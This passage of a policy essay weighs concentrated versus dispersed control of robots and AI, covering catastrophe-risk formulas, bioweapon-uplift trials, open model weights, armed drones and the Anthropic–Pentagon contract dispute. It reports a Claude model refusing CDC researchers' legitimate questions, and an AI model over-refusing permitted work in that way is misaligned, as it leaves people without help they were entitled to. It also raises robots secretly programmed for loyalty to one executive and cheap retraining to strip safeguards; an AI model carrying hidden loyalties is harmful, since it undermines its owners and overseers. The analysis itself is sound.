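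The expected number of catastrophes hasn't changed, even though this looks like a great improvement. A million holders still cause ten a year on average, but now they cause about a hundred in the bad year and none in the others. Society should prefer clustered catastrophes if the first would end everything, and spread-out ones if it could recover from one at a time but not from a hundred at once. With a shared software supplier, the simple formula therefore overstates how often disaster strikes and understates how bad a disastrous year would be.

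### Wanting to and being able to

r also combines at least three probabilities: that a holder wants to cause a catastrophe, that he is able to if he wants to, and that nobody stops him. If one holder in 100,000 wants to in a given year, one in ten of those has the skill, and defenders stop nine attempts in ten, then r is 1 in 10 million. A million holders would then produce the same 9.5 per cent risk that 10,000 produced before.

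Multiplying the three numbers is only right if they are independent, and they probably aren't, because someone who wants to do harm has a reason to buy the robots and learn the skill. Sotos points out that if even one person acquires a civilisation-ending technology in order to use it, r is 1 for that person, and the good character of the other holders makes no difference.

Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a group intent on killing people on a large scale. It was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. It had thousands of followers, plenty of money and members with scientific training. On 20 March 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Aum also sought nuclear and biological weapons,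 and he thinks it would probably have used them. It never obtained a nuclear weapon, and its biological attacks failed, with no known deaths.

So some people, including some with money and education, do want to kill on a very large scale, though in the 1990s the most destructive methods were unlikely to succeed. Aum is otherwise poor evidence about rates, because it is famous for getting as far as it did, and nobody has counted the groups that considered something similar and gave up. The subway attack needed ten men, five to release the gas and five to drive them. Robots could have replaced most of them. But none of the ten stopped the attack, so needing human helpers is a weak safeguard against a leader who can pick them from among his disciples.

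AI might help the next group succeed at biology where trained people failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested part of this worry. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

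The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 did, compared with 5 of the 76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the LLM group 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people succeeded in the LLM group than in the other. After the trial they pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

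The null result is weaker than it sounds, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result still makes a very large benefit from the models of that time unlikely.

The set-up also made the task easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practised the steps separately instead of joining them into one project, so even those who succeeded were still some way from being able to work alone. But participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs, and they used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

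Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do laboratory work may convey the skill better than text does. A robot with good enough hands could do the work itself, so its user wouldn't need the skill. We can't tell from the trial how much this would matter, and Hong and colleagues say that the result may not hold for LLMs connected to tools that automate laboratory work. If a lack of manual skill kept most of these novices from finishing, capable laboratory robots could remove a barrier that chatbots don't.

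### Defenders with the same tools

More holders also means more people who can resist. A city could use robots to guard its water supply and treat the injured, and AI to spot someone assembling a fleet. Whether these defenses keep up with the danger depends partly on how many holders there are. If the number grows tenfold, defenders have to cut the share of attempts that succeed to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

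Sotos doubts that defenders could stop a biological attack in time. Besides inventing a remedy, people have to detect the attack, identify the agent, manufacture the remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and decide to use it, all before the disease takes hold. Most of this applies poorly to robots, because a drone swarm doesn't reproduce, people notice it at once, and it runs out of power. But in both cases, defenders have to protect every target, while an attacker needs only one.

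*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways defenders can respond once a dangerous capability has spread. They can hinder or deter harmful use, reduce the chance that it succeeds, or limit the damage afterwards. With robot fleets, that could mean prosecuting people who arm delivery robots, putting barriers around crowded squares, and keeping hospitals supplied in case an attack succeeds. The great advantage of these measures over screening is that nobody has to identify the bad holder in advance.

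### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom imagines technological progress as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. He thinks a few hundred people out of billions would use one, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and that this would be enough to destroy a few hundred cities. He argues that we escaped this only because nuclear bombs happened to be hard to make.

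Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably prevent even the most serious crimes by individuals, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

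In the home-made bomb case, too many people hold a destructive power. Bostrom also describes cases in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to use such a power, as when whichever state strikes first wins. He mentions vast swarms of killer drones as a technology that might create such incentives. Spreading robots among more owners would not reduce those incentives. His two other kinds of case are harm that builds up from many people's small contributions, as with global warming, and a technology with a hidden, unintended flaw.

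One of Bostrom's arguments seems to conflict with the formula. He says that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. With 10,000 holders and r at 1 in 100,000, halving r nearly halves the risk, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. But with a million holders, halving r leaves the risk at 99.3 per cent. Bostrom doesn't know how many attackers a future technology would require to cause mass destruction, so he treats every order of magnitude, from a single attacker to thousands, as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That interval spans about 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 5 per cent of a range of six orders and 10 per cent of a range of three.

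Bostrom thinks better screening and moral improvement would help very little, so he turns to policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers can send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Such a system would be enough for many of his cases if global governance were strong enough to make every state take part.

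He concedes that the same system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that if the wrong people captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. The risks are greater for robots than for the home-made bombs in his thought experiment, because the drones that enforce the surveillance are themselves robots. A system meant to guard against many bad owners could therefore give one bad ruler enough force to rule without human supporters.

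The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and stresses the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. The hypothesis that a black ball will turn up "at some point" is also hard to test, because no run of white balls can refute it. A more specific reason for doubt in the case of robots is that a single person would need thousands of them to devastate a country, and a warehouse full of drones is easier to find than a vial. This doubt weakens if small robot factories become common, or if robots let one person make something far more destructive than robots.

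### People who mean well

People who control robots can also cause disasters while meaning well. Suppose that protesters have blocked the road to a hospital, and five local security forces each have robots that could clear it. Each commander wants what is best for the town. Clearing the road by force would do more harm than good. Four of the commanders see this and hold back, but the fifth misjudges and sends in his robots, so the harm happens even though most of the commanders judged correctly.

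Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Their formula has the same form as the one for bad holders, 1 − (1 − p)^N, but p is now the chance that a well-meaning person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good. In their example, the action's true value is −1 and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about half with four people and 58 per cent with five.

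If 1 person in 100,000 is malicious, malice becomes a serious risk only when thousands of people control robots, whereas honest error can be a serious risk with only five. So a government that restricts robots to a handful of carefully vetted commanders has dealt with malice but not with error. The risk from error depends on people making their mistakes independently and on any one of them being able to act alone.

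In 1859, the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such situations should be less ready to act alone. They can talk it over first, defer to the group, or require stronger evidence than if only they could act. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so if they estimate the value of acting to be above 0, but if four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 1.

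A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. The mutiny in Petrograd shows one way conformity can go wrong. Some soldier had to be the first to refuse to fire, before he could know that tens of thousands would follow, and if he had deferred to the group he would have kept firing. Bostrom and colleagues count one person blocking an action as a form of the same curse, so their principle applies to refusal as well as to attack. But wrongly firing on a crowd is worse, and harder to reverse, than wrongly refusing to fire. This suggests a rule for robots that requires agreement to start an attack but not to stop one.

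### A model with invented numbers

The two dangers can be added together. Suppose that K holders share all the capable robots in a country equally. Let the yearly risk that one of them seizes power be 0.05/K, assuming that a plotter with more rivals is less likely to succeed. Let the yearly risk that one of them causes some other catastrophe be 0.0005 × K, since each extra holder is another person who might cause one. (For small numbers, this is nearly the same as the many-holders formula with r at 1 in 2,000.) These numbers are all invented, and nobody has the data to estimate them.

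| Holders (K) | Risk of seizure of power | Risk from many hands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0.05% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5.00% | 5.05% |

The total is lowest at ten holders, where the two risks are equal. In general, if the first risk is a/K and the second is b × K, the best number of holders is the square root of a/b. The total changes little between 5 and 20 holders, so on these assumptions a government would gain more from avoiding the extremes than from finding the exact best number.

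The best number of holders depends heavily on the inputs. If safeguards made each holder a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe, that number would rise from 10 to 100, and the lowest total risk would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Better safeguards therefore strengthen the case for wider ownership. The calculation also treats the two kinds of disaster as equally bad, which people dispute. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is a hundred times worse than the other catastrophe would multiply a by 100 and also get 100 holders, while someone who thinks the reverse would get a single holder.

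The assumption that K holders divide the risk of seizure by K is the most doubtful part. If all ten holders buy their robots from one company that has secretly programmed them to be loyal to its chief executive, there is really one holder. The same is true if the ten are friends, or if one of them owns nine tenths of the robots. But adding a second holder might remove most of the risk if each can reliably defeat an attempt by the other. The number of owners is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless they can act separately and resist one another.

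### The case for keeping access narrow

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, as governments have tried to do with the ingredients of nuclear weapons. They would track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling, protect the parameters of leading models from theft, and have companies build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use. But they also warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and they expect rival powers to threaten sabotage against any state that seeks sole possession. In the model, they want K to be small but more than one.

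The comparison with uranium fits robots in one respect: they are physical objects made in factories, so a government can count and track them, as it can with chips. But motors, cameras and batteries are in ordinary goods everywhere, and Bostrom points out that restricting materials is useless when they are already widely available. Rules on who may control very large fleets seem more promising than rules on who may own a robot, because a person with ten thousand machines is harder to overlook and such rules would not affect most owners.

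Restrictions on the AI itself tend to weaken with time. The computing power to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, according to Bernardi and colleagues, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule aimed at a fixed level of capability would have to cover more and more people, eventually perhaps individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. Restrictions also stop good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

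### The case for open weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up restricting who can use that model. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the advantages are that publication encourages innovation, spreads decision-making power, weakens the market position of the largest companies and lets outsiders examine the model. These advantages bear directly on the risk of a seizure of power, because a buyer who can inspect and replace the software in his robots depends less on the maker's honesty, though inspection may not reveal a well-hidden loyalty.

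The drawback is that the maker can no longer act as a check on the controller. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report on open-weight models, emphasises that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and that users can cheaply retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A robot designed not to attack people offers little protection if its owner can install software without that restriction. Open models have already caused some harm. Bernardi and colleagues mention sexual images of people who never consented, and AI-generated images of child abuse.

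The unilateralist's curse also applies to publishing model weights, since the most permissive developer decides for everyone. In 2025 Anthropic said its model Opus 4 posed a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it kept the weights private. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already published the weights of its updated R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July, according to the Centre for Future Generations. General benchmarks don't measure the risk of helping people make these weapons, so R1 may have been the safer model. But if R1 was at least as dangerous, keeping Opus 4's weights private did not protect people from R1.

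Developers who keep their best models closed can delay wide access only until open models catch up. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the lag to shrink. That estimate is too old to establish the lag in late 2026. If the lag is still a matter of months, keeping the best models closed mainly delays wide access. The delay has some value, because defenders can use the stronger system during those months to find weaknesses that everyone will soon be able to exploit.

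The Centre also observes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not happened by mid-2025, and cautions against taking this as evidence of safety. That seems too strict, since it is some evidence about the models that were public then, though very little about more capable ones. It is also mostly evidence about software. Anyone can copy a model's weights for almost nothing, but a person who downloads a model that controls robots still needs the robots, and the number of people with ten thousand robots grows much more slowly than the number of downloads.

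### Between open and closed

The Centre proposes a tiered system in which developers release weights only as far as they can show is safe. Evaluators would test each model against specific threats, and more dangerous models would meet stricter conditions. This avoids treating a small translation model like a system that can plan an attack. But it requires tests that people can trust, and in 2025 companies were mostly following their own voluntary rules. If one major producer ignored the tiered system, it would have the same problem as R1 and Opus 4.

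Another option is for companies to sell a machine's services rather than the machine itself. Bostrom suggests this for DNA synthesis, where a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines. A robotics company could likewise rent out its robots by the hour and refuse suspicious jobs. Thousands of customers would benefit, few of them could retrain the robots, and the police would have only a small number of companies to watch. But this would concentrate control in those companies, so it would reduce the risk of misuse by customers while increasing the risk of misuse by the companies.

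A third approach is to divide control over a single fleet. Suppose that five officials must decide whether to send out armed robots, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, independently of the others. If any one of them can give the order, the chance that the robots go out when they shouldn't is 41 per cent. If all five must agree, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that someone wrongly blocks a necessary order is 41 per cent. If the order needs three votes, each kind of mistake has a chance of about 0.9 per cent. For this rule to work, the robots would have to ignore orders with fewer than three votes, and the software supplier would have to be unable to override it. The officials would also have to judge independently, which may not happen if all five owe their jobs to the same president.

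## Armed robots so far, and the rules on the people who use them

The five officials are invented, but police officers, soldiers and insurgents have been killing people with robots for years. In nearly every well-documented case, a human chose whom to kill and when. Most of the robots were cheap, and hardly any looked like a soldier.

### Who picks the target

With a remote-controlled weapon, a person watches a screen, picks a target and decides when to strike. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon leaves those choices to the machine and may not know what it will hit, when or where, the Turkish news outlet Anews notes. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, and an autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. Israel's Harpy, for example, a drone that armies have used since the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source.

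Many weapons fall in between. Some small drones in Ukraine need a pilot until the last few hundred metres and then lock on to the target themselves, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the people below. Long-range attack drones often fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. A human selects the target in both cases, but the person who enters coordinates is selecting a place and can't see who is there when the drone arrives.

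Outsiders often can't tell how much control people have over the weapons an army uses. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone, though many newspapers called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that a human operator had to approve each attack. Larger armies are also hard to check. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), the American military says that humans make the final decisions in that conflict, which may well be true, but the public has no way to verify it.

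### Drones over Kherson

From the summer of 2024, Russian drone pilots attacked people walking, cycling or driving near the front line in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that the attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians and were crimes against humanity. Russia denies that it targets civilians. The drones carried cameras, so the pilots could see who they were about to hit. Russian Telegram channels published some of the footage.

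The Kherson drone attacks are the clearest large case of misuse so far, and autonomy had little to do with them. Each drone needed a pilot, and each pilot could have refused or missed on purpose. Some may have, and we might not know, because a pilot who deliberately crashes a drone into a field has no reason to film it. Writers who want a human to approve every strike usually hope that person will show mercy or at least obey the law, but in Kherson enough pilots did neither for the attacks to continue for months.

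Other uses in the same war have saved lives. Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies and evacuate wounded soldiers, and have had a limited part in attacks, according to Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* A wheeled cart can pull a wounded soldier out of artillery range without a weapon or any ability to apply the laws of war.

### Foundation's humanoids

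Humanoid robot soldiers like those in films are much less advanced. Foundation, a San Francisco company founded around 2024, is developing a humanoid called Phantom for military use. Journalists agree that it has $24 million of Pentagon money, but describe the arrangement differently. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026), citing a BBC report, mentions several research contracts. A later article, Tangermann's *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a single contract to develop robot soldiers. A research contract pays for trials and doesn't mean the army has ordered a fighting force.

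Two Phantoms have reportedly been tested in Ukraine for logistics work. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says that they helped to move large objects, that each can carry up to 80 pounds, and that the company has put about ten robots into use, some of them with the US Air Force. These are all company claims. According to Open Magazine, the existing model in June 2026 had no battery, was not weatherproof, could not get up after a fall, and lacked the hand strength to fire a gun.

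Foundation says its next model will run for six hours and have wrists that can handle firearms. It aims to make 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 at under $20,000 each, about a fifth of what a humanoid cost when Todd made his estimates. Reaching that rate from about ten robots would mean multiplying output several thousandfold in little more than a year. Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded the company, says hands remain one of the biggest problems. He also told CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that customers had so far been most excited about using the robots to maintain aircraft.

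Pathak's main argument for arming humanoids is precision. Instead of bombing a building, he says, an army could send in humanoids that walk directly to the target. He also says that humans must always control decisions to kill. His argument is a good one if the army would otherwise have dropped the bomb. If a bombing kills ten bystanders on average and a robot raid kills one, replacing ten bombings with ten raids saves 90 lives. But armies leave some buildings alone today because a bomb would kill too many people and too many soldiers would die in a raid. If robots make raids so easy that the army carries out 150 of them, 150 bystanders die instead of 100. On these invented numbers, precision saves lives only if the number of attacks rises less than tenfold.

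Precision is also no help against a commander who picks the wrong target on purpose. The drones in Kherson were very precise.

Pathak has also claimed that if the United States could show 100,000 working robots, many wars would end before they started. The claim might hold for a small country deciding whether to fight the United States, but it leaves out what happens once rivals have robots too, and whether a president who no longer had to explain soldiers' deaths to voters would start more wars. LeBlanc argues against holding back on the grounds that adversaries will build the machines anyway. That argument rests on competition between countries, so a rival company in Beijing could make it too.

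Parakilas thinks that wheeled and tracked machines keep major advantages over humanoids. They are simpler and cheaper, and they sit lower, which may help them survive. Every ground robot at the front still has problems with power and with communications, which an enemy can jam. LeBlanc replies that armies have built their vehicles, tools and weapons for the human shape, so a humanoid could use all of them, which matters to someone who needs one machine for many jobs. So far, armies have found it easier to kill people with explosives carried by flying machines.

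Governments are nevertheless interested in humanoids. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, called for a confirmed battlefield result with one within six months, and Parakilas cites a Reuters report that the Chinese military is working towards humanoids for combat. Independent specialists doubt that combat humanoids will come soon, and one robotics adviser told the BBC that humanoids struggle with basic warehouse tasks. The worry about robot armies is still reasonable, but most of the armed robots that exist are not humanoids.

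### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers at the end of a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him inside a college building, and hours of negotiation failed. They then fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him. This was widely reported as the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

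Whether this was misuse depends on whether others had good reason to object. The gunman had murdered five people, was still armed and had threatened to kill more, so an officer with a rifle would have been entitled to shoot him. Critics answered that an officer in the line of fire has to shoot before he is shot, but police behind a wall with a robot might have been able to wait. A robot that keeps its operators out of danger can therefore justify more patience or allow more killing, depending on who controls it.

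The maker designed the robot to keep people away from bombs, but the police turned it into a bomb in one evening. A list of "armed robots" made that morning would not have included it, and a ban on buying armed robots would not have prevented what the police did.

San Francisco's politicians discussed the matter in advance, because a new California law required elected officials to approve police policies on military equipment. One city supervisor added a line to the draft policy forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police struck it out and proposed allowing robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors approved the proposal by eight votes to three. The police said they had no plan to put guns on robots, but might send one with explosives against a violent suspect. After a week of protests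 and national press coverage, the supervisors voted on 6 December to forbid deadly force by robots for the time being, and sent the question back to committee.

This episode can be read as showing the public's good sense or how easily the policy passed its first vote. Most of the arguments against the policy were already available when eight supervisors accepted it. The difference within the week was that more people were watching. That is encouraging about elected officials in a city with a free press, but it suggests that officials who can decide such things in private deserve less trust.

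### Drones in the hands of armed groups

By 2016 the Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq and Syria. That October, Kurdish fighters brought down one of its drones, which exploded as they were examining it and killed two of them. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, later said that about 70 drones were in the air during one 24-hour period in the battle for Mosul, and that they nearly halted the Iraqi advance.

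Other groups also began using drones in attacks. In 2018 two drones carrying explosives detonated near the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, during a military parade. In October 2023 drones killed more than 80 people at a military academy's graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria, in an attack that no group claimed. In August 2025 a drone helped bring down a police helicopter in Colombia, killing at least a dozen officers, and the government blamed dissidents from the former FARC guerrillas. Aum Shinrikyo had reportedly bought remote-controlled helicopters in the 1990s, hoping to spray nerve agent from them, but crashed them during practice flights. Drones now sold to the public take much less skill to fly.

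In these cases people controlled the drones remotely or set their course beforehand. The harm was serious but far less than the catastrophes in the many-holders calculation, partly because a small drone carries little explosive and usually needs its own operator. When Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in June 2025 and attacked bombers on their airfields, Volodymyr Zelensky said that it had used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. A state can find that many skilled pilots who will keep a secret for months, but most terrorist groups can't. Autonomy would remove the need for pilots, which is why the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

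The Islamic State would not have consulted an ethics board, and it probably would not have kept a promise or a treaty. Rules can reach such groups only through their suppliers. The rules below mostly concern companies and governments, which have reputations and customers to lose.

### Six companies promise

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The six companies promised not to weaponize their advanced mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that might reduce the danger.

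The promise has large gaps. The companies said they did not object to existing technology that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so the promise does not cover the Dallas robot or a military drone. Signatories can also sell armies unarmed robots that scout or carry ammunition. Nobody monitors compliance, and the letter sets no penalty for breaking the promise. Ghost Robotics, an American firm whose robot dog had appeared at a trade show with a rifle on its back a year earlier, did not sign, and Foundation did not exist yet.

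The six makers seem to have kept their promise, since none of them appears to have sold a general-purpose robot with a weapon attached. But the promise did much less to restrain controllers. In 2023 American Marines fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia showed journalists a robot dog with an automatic rifle, which also looked like a Unitree. Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. This may be true, because its dogs are cheap and anyone can buy one from a reseller, so a maker can keep its promise and still have its robots armed by others.

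The signatories also had a commercial reason to promise. Most of their customers run warehouses, factories and laboratories, and the signatories worried in the letter that weapons would damage public trust in robots. This makes the promise more believable, because the companies would lose money by breaking it. It would stop being believable if armies became their largest customers, because the companies would then have a commercial reason to arm their robots, as Foundation has had from the start.

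### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With a contract, unlike a promise, the customer signs too. The most important test of such a contract so far is a dispute over software, the language model Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The dispute matters for robots because a fully autonomous weapon might use such a model to choose its targets.

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for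 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

Anthropic's case was partly about engineering. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's leading AI systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained soldiers show every day. He did not oppose them in principle, and thought they "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to help with research to make them more reliable, but said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

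The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. Amodei argued that if this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Limiting the military to lawful uses therefore protects people only as well as the law does. Weapons raise a similar problem. American law does not forbid fully autonomous ones, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force is a policy the department can rewrite.

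Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. A serious argument supports his position. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress makes, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a company can decide which lawful operations its software will support, it shares in military power without accountability, and the next company to do so might have worse reasons. This should trouble anyone who fears misuse by the makers of AI, whichever side they took at the start.

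The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, which Amodei agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason for the steps the government took next. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. As Amodei complained, this meant treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The government formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

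Courts reached different results on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after designating it as a potential saboteur, and told the company "we are very close here". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both results could follow from the same facts.

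| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation blocked permanently | Designation upheld |

The majority on the D.C. Circuit thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The CDC had been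 using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The majority held that the risk did not have to involve malice, while the dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request. *D.C. Circuit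 Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review, 2026) says that military contractors should treat the upheld designation as binding unless the court grants a rehearing, even though the California injunction against the other designation still stands.

The most telling fact about restraint in the California order may be that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its limits on military use or to see how the military used Claude. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably never have known. To the extent that the limits worked, they relied on the customer keeping to an agreement it had signed, and perhaps on the chance that some employee would object to breaking it. (Training a model to refuse is a different kind of limit, since it works inside the machine.) The terms still helped, because they made the Pentagon ask for permission, which turned a private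 decision about autonomous weapons and surveillance into a public argument. But a contract is a weak restraint when the customer can punish the supplier for insisting on it, and one supplier's refusal achieves little if others agree.

### Treaties and the trouble with consensus

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member formally objects.

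The convention has nearly 130 members. If each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others, the many-holders formula, applied to governments instead of owners, gives a 73 per cent chance that at least one would refuse. Governments' decisions are not really independent, and a small state that finds itself alone usually gives way, but a large one doesn't have to.

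In September 2026 a group of governmental experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, partly by leaving out the hardest question, whether the rules would be legally binding. Earlier drafts had proposed banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the others. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

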